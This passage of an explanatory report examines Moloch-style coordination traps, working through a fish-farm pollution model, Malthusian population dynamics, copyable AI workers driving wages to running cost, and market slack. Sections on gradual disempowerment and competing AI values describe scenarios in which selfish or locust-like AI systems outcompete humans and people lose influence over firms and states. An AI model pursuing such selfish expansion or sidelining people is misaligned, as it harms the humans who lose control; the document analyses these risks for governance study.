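# Whether Moloch-style coordination failures still shape modern societies, and what that means for AI governance

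## What a Moloch-style trap is and when it holds

In a Moloch-style trap, each party does best for itself by acting in a certain way, but when everyone acts that way, all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem, and some writers on technology call it a multipolar trap. In overfishing, for example, each crew gains by catching more fish, but together the crews deplete the stock. The parties may be people, firms, states or even animals, and they can fall into the trap even when none of them is malicious or misinformed.

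People disagree about how much such traps still matter in rich societies. One view is that economic growth has ended the worst of them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long rebuttal on the personal blog Nintil, argues that the Industrial Revolution ended the age in which population growth consumed every gain in output, though nobody intended this, and that people who deal with one another repeatedly mostly learn to cooperate. Other writers see the traps today in pollution, contests for status and the race to build advanced AI. People disagree partly because they use one name for several mechanisms, so it helps to first establish what conditions a trap requires.

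### Alexander's essay

The name comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He took it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for everything cruel in the modern city. Alexander meant it as a figure of speech, because he thought that picturing the system as an agent shows how unlike an agent it is. The name has since spread into technical work. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traced the title of an AI paper back to the essay.

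In Alexander's account, all the traps follow one pattern. A competition rewards whoever has the most of some quantity X, and competitors get a chance to trade away something else they value for more X. Those who do so outcompete those who refuse. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off because they have lost what they traded away.

He gives fourteen varied examples. In one, rats on an island breed until food runs short, and then the rats that spend time on art die out. Others include garment makers who would like to pay their workers more but would lose customers to cheaper rivals, parents who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, countries that arm because their neighbours do, and cancer cells. In his last four examples (college degrees, scientific publishing, corporate welfare and the US Congress), competition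 is weaker and causes lasting waste rather than ruin. For instance, science would gain if all journals insisted on more reliable methods, but no single journal gains by doing so alone.

If competition worked like this without limit, life would be far worse than it is. Alexander names four restraints. The first is excess resources. A few animals that find a dead whale on the sea floor can live in plenty until the rest arrive, and he thinks humanity is now enjoying a similar windfall. The second is physical limits, since a slave owner who starves his workers gets less work out of them. The third is that competition can serve the people it depends on. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. Alexander stresses how easily competition can stop serving them, for example when a pesticide raises yields but sickens customers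 who don't know about it, or when a baby boom brings five applicants for every job. The fourth is coordination, meaning agreements with some way of enforcing them. It can come from governments, guilds, religions or students who shun cheats.

Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints. Drugs and machines overcome the body's limits. Minds that can copy themselves could multiply until they had used up any surplus. Robots that replace workers would leave employers with no reason to please those workers. He accepts that the internet helps people to organise, but thinks a superintelligent AI would hold more power than any coalition that tried to bind it. He describes the opposite of a trap as a garden in which a single gardener decides where everything grows. Since giving one human being that much power risks producing a Stalin, he hopes the gardener will be a superintelligent AI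 that shares human values. Alexander argues from examples and doesn't measure how common the traps are or how much harm they do, and his forecast about technology depends on how sound his analysis of each restraint is.

### A lake with 1,000 fish farms

Alexander's most fully worked example appears in Slate Star Codex's *Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of a text he wrote about five years earlier, before the essay. A thousand competing companies each own one fish farm on a lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month when the water is clean. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700.

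Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. Others notice and copy him. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, the polluters earn $600 each, less than the $700 they earned when everyone filtered, and the farms that still filter earn $300. Steve now proposes a pact. Everybody signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the pact breaks down as the earlier arrangement did.

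Let k be the number of farms running without a filter. A farm without one earns 1,000 − k dollars, and a farm with one earns 700 − k. An owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to the added pollution, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. When k reaches 300, the polluters earn $700, the same as if every farm ran a filter, and above 300 they earn less than that. Yet any polluter who switched his filter back on alone would lose another $299.

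The same reasoning gives a general test. Write n for the number of parties, c for what restraint costs the party that practises it, and d for the harm that this restraint spares each party. Someone who acts alone pays c and gets back d, which is a bad bargain if c is larger than d. If all act together, each pays c and gets back n times d, which is a good bargain if c is smaller than nd. A trap exists when both are true:

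d < c < nd

On the lake this reads 1 < 300 < 1,000. The rest of the report calls it the trap condition.

### Ways out of the lake

A cheaper filter ends the trap only if it costs less than $1 a month, because every farm would then install one out of self-interest. At $50 a month the trap still holds, since the owner gets back only $1.

Penalties are more promising. Any charge above $299 on an unfiltered farm makes filtering the better choice if the authorities catch every offender. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed $2,990. This is Alexander's own solution, in which Steve declares himself King of the Lake and uses force against anyone who will not filter. It could work in theory, but the danger is that a king could abuse his position. The lake earns $700,000 a month more when every farm filters than when none do, and he could keep nearly all of that before the farms would be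 better off without him. In a related reply, reproduced in *David Friedman's Answers to the Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2016), the economist David Friedman argues that individually rational choices can add up to a bad result for the group under a government as well as in a market. Alexander accepts much of this in the later essay, where officials protect corporate welfare for fear of losing donors.

Having fewer owners would also solve the problem. A company with m farms saves itself m dollars with each filter it installs, so it will filter voluntarily once m exceeds 300. Three companies sharing the lake equally would each filter their own farms' waste, but four companies with 250 farms each would not. Slate Star Codex points out that dividing the lake into private parcels, the usual libertarian answer for a shared resource, would not help because the waste drifts across the boundaries.

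The farms also face the same choice again every month, and repetition can make restraint profitable. Suppose each farm filters as long as all the others do, and a single defection ends all filtering for good. A defector then earns $999 once and nothing afterwards, while a farm that keeps filtering earns $700 every month. If a dollar due next month is worth δ today, with δ between 0 and 1, the stream of $700 payments is worth 700/(1 − δ), which beats 999 when δ is at least 299/999, or about 0.30. Cheating therefore pays only if an owner values next month's dollar at less than about 30 cents, and few businesses are that impatient. Nintil uses this kind of reasoning to argue that one-off dilemmas are rare and that smart people solve the repeated ones. For a lake with five farms, the argument would be strong.

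With a thousand farms, the threat is very hard to use. An idle filter costs each neighbour $1 out of $700, too little to notice among a farm's ordinary ups and downs, so somebody has to inspect. Inspection is itself a smaller trap, because whoever does it bears the cost for everyone else's benefit. Filters also break down by accident. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given month, at least one on the lake will fail in about 63% of months, and a rule that ends all filtering after one lapse would be unlikely to last the season. If the farms forgive small lapses instead, Mike can pass off a deliberate shutdown as a breakdown. Cooperation is also only one stable outcome of the repeated game, and another is that nobody filters and nobody expects anyone to.

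Nintil also suggests that Alexander's pessimism depends on treating people as 100% selfish, and that 95% would be enough to lift most of it. As a rough check, suppose a 95% selfish owner in the lake example counts a neighbour's lost dollar as 5 cents of his own. He then counts the $999 of harm to his neighbours as about $50, which is less than his $299 gain, so he switches the filter off. He would keep it on only if he counted each dollar as about 30 cents or more. If the filter cost $50, 5 cents would be enough. Nintil is therefore right that small departures from selfishness can matter a great deal, but whether they do depends on how large the owner's gain is compared with the harm to others.

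### Three games that look alike

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Liv Boeree, who has done much to popularise the term, says Moloch usually operates in prisoner's dilemmas with many players. In the original dilemma, the authorities press each of two prisoners to inform on the other. Each is better off informing whatever the other does, but together they do best if both keep quiet. The lake has this structure, but small changes to the payoffs turn it into a different game with a different remedy. The table shows what one farm earns per month in three versions of the game.

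| Version of the lake | Only this farm pollutes | All filter | None filter | Only this farm filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: filter costs $300 | $999 | $700 | $0 | −$299 |
| Stag hunt: filter costs $300, and buyers pay each farm $400 more if the whole lake is clean | $999 | $1,100 | $0 | −$299 |
| Deadlock: filter costs $1,200 | $999 | −$200 | $0 | −$1,199 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party ranks the outcomes from best to worst as lone defection, joint restraint, joint defection, lone restraint. A stag hunt swaps the first two, so joint restraint is best. In that version of the lake, each farm owner would rather run his filter if everyone else does, and he leaves it off only because he fears that somebody else will. An open inspection might reassure him enough without any fines. In deadlock, the order is lone defection, joint defection, joint restraint, lone restraint.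 Two rivals who both think a race is worth its dangers are in this position. They prefer racing to mutual restraint, so there is no trap for a treaty to help them escape.

In his essay, Alexander also imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Everybody hates the system, but it continues. Nintil answers that somebody would say over dinner that it is nonsense, the family would agree, and the word would pass from friend to friend until the rules collapsed. That is plausible, because this case is closer to a stag hunt than the lake is. Nobody wants to go on once they are sure that the rest will stop, and talk among people who trust each other can make them sure. Talk would not be enough to clean the lake, because a farmer who learned that all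 his neighbours had agreed to filter could still make $299 a month by breaking his word.

Boycotts fall somewhere in between. Slate Star Codex describes a widget maker with a million customers, each paying $100 a year, who commits an outrage that earns it an extra $10 million. Switching to a rival costs a customer $50. A boycott makes the outrage unprofitable only if more than 100,000 customers join, so a customer who expects fewer would waste her $50 by switching, and one who expects more can leave the boycott to them. Only a customer whose own switch would take the total past 100,000 has a reason to join. Assurance that others will take part doesn't solve this problem, because too much of it tempts people to stay out.

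These situations are negative-sum, though people often mistakenly describe them all as zero-sum. In a zero-sum game one side's gain equals the other's loss, so no outcome is better for everybody and the players have nothing to agree about. When Steve switches off his filter, he gains $299 and his neighbours lose $999, so the farms as a group lose $700. If all the farms follow him, together they lose $700,000. A pact is worth having because it can prevent that loss. The confusion probably comes from contests for rank, where the prize is zero-sum (one party can move up only if another moves down) but the effort everyone puts into winning it is an additional loss.

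### Survival pressure and temptation

Alexander's examples involve two different forces: survival pressure, which ruins or eliminates whoever practises restraint, and temptation, which only makes restraint less advantageous. He writes of those who refuse the bargain as dying out. This is literally true of his rats, and a garment maker who pays too much may well go bankrupt, but parents who decline a second job survive, though with a worse school district.

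The lake contains both, at different stages. A farm that keeps its filter earns 700 − k dollars a month, where k is the number of other farms that have switched theirs off. While k is below 700, the farm still makes a profit, though a smaller one than the farms without filters. Once k passes 700, it loses money every month and closes unless it has slack, meaning spare resources that let it forgo an advantage and survive. An owner with $300 a month from another business could run the only filter on the lake indefinitely, though he would be $299 a month richer without it.

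The condition for a trap does not include income, which matters for the claim that growth has made these traps historical. If every farm's earnings rose tenfold while the filter and the harm cost the same as before, each owner could easily afford to filter but would have no more reason to. The harm might grow with earnings, though. If each farm's waste takes 0.1% of every farm's earnings, as it does in Alexander's figures, earnings would have to pass $300,000 a month, 300 times the original amount, before an owner gained by filtering.

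Slack still matters a good deal. Under survival pressure, the owners' wishes make no difference, because scrupulous owners go out of business and others take their place. Where there is only temptation, scrupulous owners stay in business, and a social norm or a modest fine can build on their restraint. Growth can therefore turn a trap that nobody could resist into one that people could resist but mostly do not, so evidence that restraint no longer ruins anyone does not show that people practise it.

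### Whether "Moloch" explains anything

A common complaint about the essay is that it gives a lurid new name to something scholars had studied for decades. Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why large groups fail to pursue interests that their members share, Garrett Hardin described the ruin of common pastures in 1968, and Elinor Ostrom documented communities that avoided such ruin by making their own rules. In *A Public Ownership Resolution of the Tragedy of the Commons*, Roemer (1989) also analysed a society of fishers who own a lake in common. Each fisher decides how long to fish while taking the others' labour as given, and each extra hour brings in less because the fish grow scarcer.

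This is correct as a point about theory. Even the idea that the scrupulous die out comes from Hardin, who argued that people without a conscience about family size would outbreed those with one. The essay adds a range of examples, from cancer to Congress, and the forecast that technology will undo the restraints. The new name also has a drawback, because a reader who knows only the essay may think the choice is between the trap and the single gardener, when Ostrom's communities avoided the trap without a gardener.

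The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a deeper objection in his dialogue *Meditations on Mot*. One speaker proposes to blame most human suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who stands for the lack of technology. Mot is why disease and poverty persist, he says, and why nobody lives on other planets. His friend objects that no single force holds technology back; everyone starts without it, and developing it is hard. The first speaker replies that everyone starts without coordination too, so blaming its absence on Moloch explains no more than blaming disease on Mot.

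Ngo traces the appeal of Moloch to the image of the gardener, which makes coordination look like a matter of putting someone in charge. He thinks coordination is more like invention. It needs new concepts, such as the limited liability company, and much practical work on trust, standards and competing interests. It also needs protection against people who would hijack it, since fascist and communist dictators rose to power by praising unity. He would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop using it as an explanation for the state of the world.

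The objection succeeds against the broad version of Alexander's claim, in which one force is behind prisons, arms races and Las Vegas. The parallel with technology is weaker inside a particular trap. Nobody profits by forgetting how to make a wheel, but every owner on a clean lake can make $299 a month by polluting it. An agreement to show restraint has to hold against that constant incentive. This is why the Filter Pact falls apart after everyone but Mike has signed it, and why it would fall apart again if they all signed it again with nothing else changed.

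## How growth ended competition for subsistence, and whether AI could restore it

Alexander's rats, which breed until food runs short, go back to an argument that the economist Thomas Malthus made about people in 1798. Malthus reasoned that a population can keep multiplying while the food supply grows only by steady amounts, so the population catches up with the food supply and general poverty follows. Of the traps in Alexander's essay, this one probably did the most harm for the longest time, but it is also the most likely to be over, at least for humans.

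### The Malthusian model

Economists use a simple two-part model of the process. In the first part, income per person falls as population rises on a fixed amount of land, because additional farmers have to work smaller plots or poorer soil. The size of this effect depends on land's share, the percentage by which output would rise with 1% more land. When land's share is 0.5, 1% more people on the same land means about 0.5% less income per person.

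The second part is that population grows when income exceeds subsistence, the level at which births balance deaths. Better-fed people marry earlier, and fewer of their children die. Suppose population growth is proportional to how far income exceeds subsistence, so that population grows 1% a year when income is one and a half times subsistence and 2% a year when it is twice subsistence.

Write g for the yearly growth of productivity, a for land's share, b for population growth at twice subsistence, and x for income as a multiple of subsistence. Population then grows at b(x − 1) a year, and

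growth of income per person = g − a·b·(x − 1)

If x is high, population growth eats up more than productivity adds, and income falls. If x is low, income rises. It comes to rest where the two terms cancel:

x − 1 = g / (a·b)

Before industry, productivity grew very slowly. With growth of 0.02% a year, a at 0.5 and b at 2%, the formula gives 0.0002/0.01, or 0.02, so people live 2% above subsistence. If productivity grows 1% a year, they live at twice subsistence and stay there, while the population doubles every 35 years. The formula doesn't include the level of technology, so a society that invents a better plough and then nothing else ends up with more people at the old income.

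This is a Moloch-style trap because most of the loss from an extra person falls on others. With land's share at 0.5, each additional person lowers other people's combined income by about half of one average income. Parents who decide against another child prevent that loss, but in a population of a million they receive only about a millionth of the benefit. Whether a large, poor population is bad is a separate question. Nintil points out that a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by total happiness, might prefer it to a small, rich one.

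### Evidence from before the Industrial Revolution

No one kept income statistics for most of this period. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) infers world output from world population by assuming that consumption was typically near subsistence until a few centuries ago, so his figures can't confirm that assumption. Skeletons provide better evidence of living standards. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *tuesday economic growth blogging*, argues that typical populations between 3000 BC and AD 1500 must have been very poor, because parents who could afford better food would not have let their children grow up four inches shorter than they might have been. Disease also stunts growth, so height is an imperfect measure of diet, but a gap of that size is hard to reconcile with comfortable living. DeLong (2026), in *The Practice & Scope of Economic History*, adds that people became shorter,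 sicker and more unequal when they gave up hunting and gathering to farm wheat, rice and maize.

Population growth fits too. Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias' *Our Big Oops* that population once doubled roughly every thousand years, or 0.07% a year. DeLong guesses that resource scarcity matters half as much as technology, which corresponds to a land share of 0.5. If income stayed level, productivity must have grown about 0.035% a year, and the formula puts people about 3.5% above subsistence.

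In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the ancient historian Bret Devereaux accepts that some of this happened. Wages came under pressure as medieval Europe's population grew, and they often rose after the Black Death killed much of it. He objects to a looser use of Malthus by readers who tell him that it made no difference to ordinary people whether they lived under Rome or Sparta, because population growth would inevitably soon make a better-run society just as miserable.

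His main answer is that farming societies grew slowly even when they were well fed, so population could take centuries to catch up with an improvement in farming or trade. By then a plague, an invasion or another invention had often changed the situation. The model supports this. If productivity suddenly doubles, half of the extra income is gone after about 40 years, but people are still about 10% better off after 165 years. If population responds a quarter as strongly, these periods lengthen to about 150 and 630 years, which is longer than most states last.

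Devereaux also points out that world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, without settling at a ceiling. This counts against Malthus's picture of a fixed limit, but not against the model above, where population keeps growing as long as productivity does. His point about comforts is harder to reconcile with the model. Two societies may both feed people 3,000 calories a day while one also has tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct. These comforts do little to raise birth rates, so population growth need not cancel them out, and towns full of people who no longer farm can make some of them cheaper. The model is a reasonable account of why food stayed scarce for thousands of years, but a poor guide to how well people lived in a given century.

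### How people escaped

Industry changed two of the numbers in the model, one of which was land's share, since a factory needs much less land than a farm for the same output. The fastest-growing human groups double about every 20 years, which is growth of 3.5% a year. Population growth at that rate lowers yearly income growth by 1.75 percentage points when land's share is 0.5, but by less than 0.2 points when it is 0.05, so even modest progress more than offsets it.

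The other was the response of population to income. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first and population surges. Some decades later birth rates fall as well, and the surge ends. Devereaux thinks Malthus mistook the start of Britain's surge for a permanent law. Every society that has completed the transition has done so only once, and latecomers have often done it faster. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put world fertility at about 2.25 births per woman, compared with about 5 in the 1960s. Where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 to stay steady, and more than half of all countries are now below that. South Korea had about 0.75 in 2024. Devereaux expects world population, now 8.2 billion, to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and says farmers can already grow enough food for that many.

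When population stops responding to income, incomes no longer settle at a fixed level. If population grows 0.5% a year however rich people become, productivity growth of 1% raises incomes by 0.75% a year, even with land's share at 0.5. Incomes then double about every 93 years, whereas before they would have stopped rising at twice subsistence level. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the average return to labour in the industrial age at about 20 times subsistence level.

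This escape happened without any agreement among parents. Overcoming Bias' *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* lists nine common explanations for the fall in fertility, including contraception, longer education, pensions that replace children as security in old age, and entertainment that competes with family life. In all of them, parents have fewer children for their own reasons, so restraint is no longer a sacrifice that others can exploit. Nintil is therefore right that the trap went away as a side effect of innovation, and that incomes could return to subsistence only if fertility rose well above two again. It also follows that the escape will last only as long as parents prefer small families.

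### Hanson's "dream time"

In *This is the Dream Time*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the present is a brief exception between two long ages of subsistence. Growth has to end at some point. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Fertility can recover, because some groups (he names Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons) have continued to have large families in rich countries. Unless a strong central power prevents it, he expects such groups to outgrow the economy until incomes are back near subsistence. He doesn't think this would be terrible, and expects people to be "basically happy".

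A group of one million that doubles every 20 years passes eight billion in 260 years. Hanson cites the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) as groups that have been doubling at this rate. According to Nintil, Alexander takes some comfort from how many children leave such groups, but Hanson's rate already accounts for past departures because it measures actual growth. Their growth would slow only if members left at a higher rate or had fewer children. Either could happen, as it did in most religious groups that once had large families. No one has good evidence on how a group behaves once it makes up a tenth of a country and is no longer a small minority that can keep to itself.

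Even if Hanson is right about the distant future, competition for subsistence might not return for centuries, and Nintil's argument requires no more than that. Their main disagreement is about how slack affects people in the meantime. Hanson thinks wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes. Because rich people can hold wildly false beliefs and still live long, happy lives, he thinks people today act on delusions more than people in any earlier era did.

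He later broadened this into a worry about what he calls cultural drift. Three hundred years ago, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease soon destroyed any that picked up harmful habits. Today a single elite culture covers most of the world, its norms change quickly, and cultures rarely die, so bad norms can build up uncorrected. He expects population, the economy and innovation to decline in turn, until small fertile groups take over, grow rich and drift as well. In *dreamtime drift*, on Overcoming Bias, he says his original essay missed how fast culture was changing from within and how painful it would be to restore the pressures that once corrected it.

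Low fertility is his best example, since healthy species do not normally shrink in times of plenty. His other examples, such as over-regulation and too much spending on medicine, are much less clear. He calls a habit maladaptive if it leaves fewer descendants, whether or not it makes people's lives worse. His only estimate of how much correction has slowed, a factor of about 5.5, comes from asking five AI language models, so it should carry little weight. Still, his worry is a useful corrective to Alexander's essay, which contains little about what might go wrong when competition is too weak.

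### Copyable workers

Hanson considers AI as one possible cure for cultural drift because he expects human-level AIs to earn Malthusian wages. This follows from the Malthusian model if AI workers take the place of people, the cost of running one takes the place of subsistence, and whatever remains scarce, such as energy and sites, takes the place of land. Human populations cannot grow much faster than 3.5% a year, but a firm can copy a program as fast as it can obtain computers.

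Suppose the number of AI workers grows 100% a year when their wage is twice their running cost. If a is still 0.5 and productivity grows 1% a year, the formula gives 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Wages then settle 2% above running cost, the same margin as for medieval peasants, whose technology improved fifty times more slowly. To keep wages at twice running cost, productivity would have to grow 50% a year. AI might speed up research enough to raise the margin somewhat, and productivity growth of 10% a year would make it 20%, but wages would still be close to running cost.

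The adjustment would also be quick. If productivity suddenly doubled, half of the wage gain would disappear in about ten months. Devereaux defends pre-industrial societies by arguing that something usually happened before population caught up, but that argument would be of little use here.

There is also little reason to expect a demographic transition among AI workers. Parents have smaller families because they want other things as well, but a firm that owns an AI worker makes another copy whenever the copy will earn more than it costs. A firm that holds back leaves the profit to its rivals. A firm might restrict the number of copies to keep wages up, but only if it owned all of them.

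Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one version of this world. Its workers are "ems" (emulations), computer simulations of scanned human brains. Most are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and they work hard for wages near subsistence. Their economy may double every month or so. Ordinary humans live on their investments instead of working. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge, thinks that minds built from scratch are more likely than emulations, but that the difference hardly matters in the end. Either kind might multiply until limited by the energy available on Earth, in the solar system or in the galaxy, and strong selection would follow. He adds that AIs could pass some of what they learn directly to each other, somewhat as bacteria exchange genes, which might make them more alike.

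### What people would live on

If AI workers can do everything that people do, human wages fall to about what it costs to run the AI. If running an AI that does an accountant's job costs $1 an hour, accountants will earn about $1.02 an hour, whatever their rent and food cost. This is worse than the original trap, where wages could not stay below what a person needs to live, because people died and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up.

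The effect on total human income depends on who owns what. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a model in which AI is a perfect substitute for labour, and each added unit of AI lowers both the wage and the return on AI itself. The table shows a simple case of this kind. Output starts at 100, split equally between workers and the owners of scarce resources. AI workers then join the human ones while the resources stay fixed.

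| AI workers per human worker | Total output | Total human wages | Income of resource owners | Share of output that would restore human wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 9 | 316 | 16 | 158 | 11% |
| 99 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 | 4.5% |

By the last row, people who own only their labour have lost 90% of their income, while owners of scarce resources receive ten times as much as before. Competition drives down what each AI worker earns, so owning AI workers is less secure than it sounds, and the lasting gains go to people who own things that nobody can copy.

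The last column is the basis of a hopeful argument. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* proposes giving a small share of the growing output to workers whose labour has lost its value, and in this example that share shrinks as output grows. Nintil similarly argues that robot owners would be so rich that a tiny donation would be enough. In the last row, the AI workers' earnings all go on running them, so the money has to come from the resource owners, who would give up 9% of their income. They could easily afford it, since they'd still have nine times what they started with.

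All of this assumes that AI can replace people completely. If customers insist on human priests or poets, some human wages will hold up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, dismisses that hope because those customers are humans who somehow still have money to spend. He expects human labour to be hopelessly uncompetitive in almost every job once technology has gone as far as it can. Because his claim is about that limit, it is little evidence of how the next few decades will go.

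### Gradual disempowerment

Even if a transfer is cheap, someone must have the power to insist on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people might lose that power without any AI seizing it. Firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that can raise its revenue from AI companies and defend itself with machines has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each firm or ministry replaces people where a machine does the job better, and the losses of influence add up.

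*Gradual Disempowerment* also cites Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's account of how competition would drive the process. Companies that automate their decisions act faster than those that wait for humans, and they close deals faster with other automated companies. A firm that keeps humans in charge loses business for both reasons. Eventually, the automated industries might be able to supply one another without any human customers.

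This has the structure of a Moloch-style trap, and it involves survival pressure. A government might pay for the transfer by taxing AI workers. If they earn 2% above running cost, a 5% tax on their wages makes them all unprofitable, and their owners will move them to a country without the tax. A tax on land and energy sites is safer because the sites can't be moved. But it doesn't stop a rival state from spending the same money on weapons, and the sites' owners would have the means and motive to oppose the tax. Whether people keep their share may therefore depend on securing it while employers and governments still need them.

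*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume technology will advance without interruption while humans lose influence. This assumption is weak, because if wages fell by two thirds in a few years, as in the second row of the table, the result would probably be strikes, new governments and bans on some uses of AI while people still had votes. The process is more dangerous if people lose influence long before their wages fall, since they would have less to protest about.

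### Whether good values can compete

Carlsmith asks whether good values could still lose if people avoid all this and every AI faithfully serves a human owner. He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the thing valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Human values could likewise direct the future even if AIs did all the work. But he worries that some values might be a handicap in themselves.

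Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay treats two problems as one. The first is negative-sum competition, as when several groups race to settle the universe and burn much of what they find to stay ahead, though all of them would prefer to go slower. Coordination can solve this, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make coordination easier. The second problem arises if a good agent can't copy whatever strategy works for its rivals. In many contests it can. Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with happy people can gather resources in exactly the same way as someone who wants to fill it with paper clips, and they differ only in what they eventually do with those resources.

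His counterexample is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which no agent that wanted the galaxy for anything, even paper clips, would do. This isn't a Moloch-style trap, because a locust prefers the race to any truce and so would accept no pact. Good agents may also have milder handicaps, such as refusing to lie, stopping to reflect, or having fragile humans to protect.

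Carlsmith sees no remedy except to stop such agents from arising or growing strong. The control this would require also frightens him, because it could end in tyranny or stagnation. The stakes depend partly on whether defence is easier than attack in space. One commenter on the talk put the chance that it is at about 80% and estimated that ignoring locusts would forfeit about 20% of the future's value. These are guesses, and Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about a kind of war that no one has fought.

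In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026), a talk he gave in December 2025, Millidge takes a more favourable view of competition itself. He begins with plankton, which compete as fiercely as any creature in one large, fairly uniform ocean. Their competition has produced enormous variety, and no single best plankton has ever replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and because each has a limited supply of energy, none can be good at everything.

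He then argues that it produced human values as well. A group that cooperates beats individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty. It also favoured anger at cheats, which deters cheating. Moral rules like the ban on stealing sum up what usually works among people who will meet again. Millidge doesn't think slack sustains values, and he thinks, much as Hanson does, that creatures under no pressure mostly drift.

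Millidge thinks AIs might arrive at similar values, but only if there are many of them with roughly equal power, and they can gain by trading, remember how others behaved and communicate well. They must also face some risk of deception, and have too little computing power to work out in every case whether cheating would benefit them. He acknowledges that AIs might not meet these conditions. Some may become far stronger than others. They may read each other's code so well that nobody can deceive anyone, in which case they would cooperate easily but many human virtues would have no purpose. They may merge with each other, or calculate with so little effort that they need no rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Dan Hendrycks, who draws a bleaker conclusion from the same biology and expects evolution to favour selfish AIs.

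Millidge's argument undermines the idea that hard competition always erodes values, but it is weaker as a reason for humans to feel safe. Competition that once produced kindness may not preserve it under new conditions, and the kindness it produced was mainly among creatures that could help or hurt one another. Humans have treated most other animals far worse than they treat each other. People whose labour is worth $1.02 an hour would not have roughly equal power with anyone, so they might be excluded from cooperation.

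Millidge says he has no good answers to this, but he suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can keep up, and aligning as many AIs as possible with human values so that those AIs can band together against the rest. The second idea is more practical, but copying AIs would push their earnings down towards their running costs. An AI that earned 2% above its running cost and spent 3% of its earnings on protecting humans would lose money, unless its rivals had to do the same.

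## What market competition forces on firms and who bears the cost

An AI that loses money by protecting humans is in the same position as Alexander's garment maker, who can't afford to raise wages unless competitors do too. Alexander concludes from such cases that if competition is intense enough, a firm has to give up everything it values except profit.

The argument is that when many firms sell the same product, buyers choose the cheapest, and the price falls until it barely covers an efficient producer's costs. A firm that spends money on anything production doesn't require can't raise its price to cover the expense and has no reserves to pay for it. It closes, and only firms that never spent the money are left. Suppose a shirt sells for $10, of which $3 goes to wages and 20 cents to the owner. A 10% raise costs 30 cents a shirt, so an owner who grants it alone loses 10 cents on every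 shirt. If all his rivals grant it too, the price can rise to about $10.30, and buyers pay for the raise.

The conclusion follows if firms really do sell the same product at a price that barely covers costs. Most don't.

### How much slack firms have

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and points out that most turn out much better than the theory predicts. Few employers pay only the minimum wage, many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Mowshowitz thinks this happens too consistently to be luck.

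Zvi explains this in a sequel, *Perfect Competition*. Economists use that term for a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, free entry and exit, and no transport costs or trade barriers. Zvi accepts that such a market would destroy everything except what firms compete on. Since much of value survives, he concludes that real competition must be imperfect.

His next essay, *Imperfect Competition* (2019), shows how far ordinary shops are from the textbook model of perfect competition. Identical packs of butter cost $3.19 in one supermarket, $3.79 a block away and about $4.49 in a third shop nearby. A shop can charge 40% more for butter and stay open because people want to buy everything in one trip and don't remember every price. Farmers at a street market have even more freedom because their produce varies and regular customers trust them. Many grow what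 they like growing, even if another crop would pay better.

Zvi also argues that firms without any slack tend not to last. A firm that has cut every cost has no reserves when sales slump, so bad years can put the leanest firms out of business along with the wasteful ones. He accepts that this check on cost-cutting might disappear in a distant future where technology stops changing and shocks become rare.

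He thinks some markets are harsher than perfect competition because firms can't easily leave them. Investors rush into a business hoping to dominate it later, and the firms then sell below cost for years because closing would mean losing the investment. His examples are ride-hailing and, at times, airlines. Recent price wars among Chinese manufacturers look similar.

Zvi's examples are good evidence against the claim that firms never have a choice, but weaker evidence that firms use their slack well. In one example, US rules protect car dealers from competition by forcing most new car sales through them, and Zvi describes salesmen using that protection to mislead and wear down their customers.

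### Where the lost profit goes

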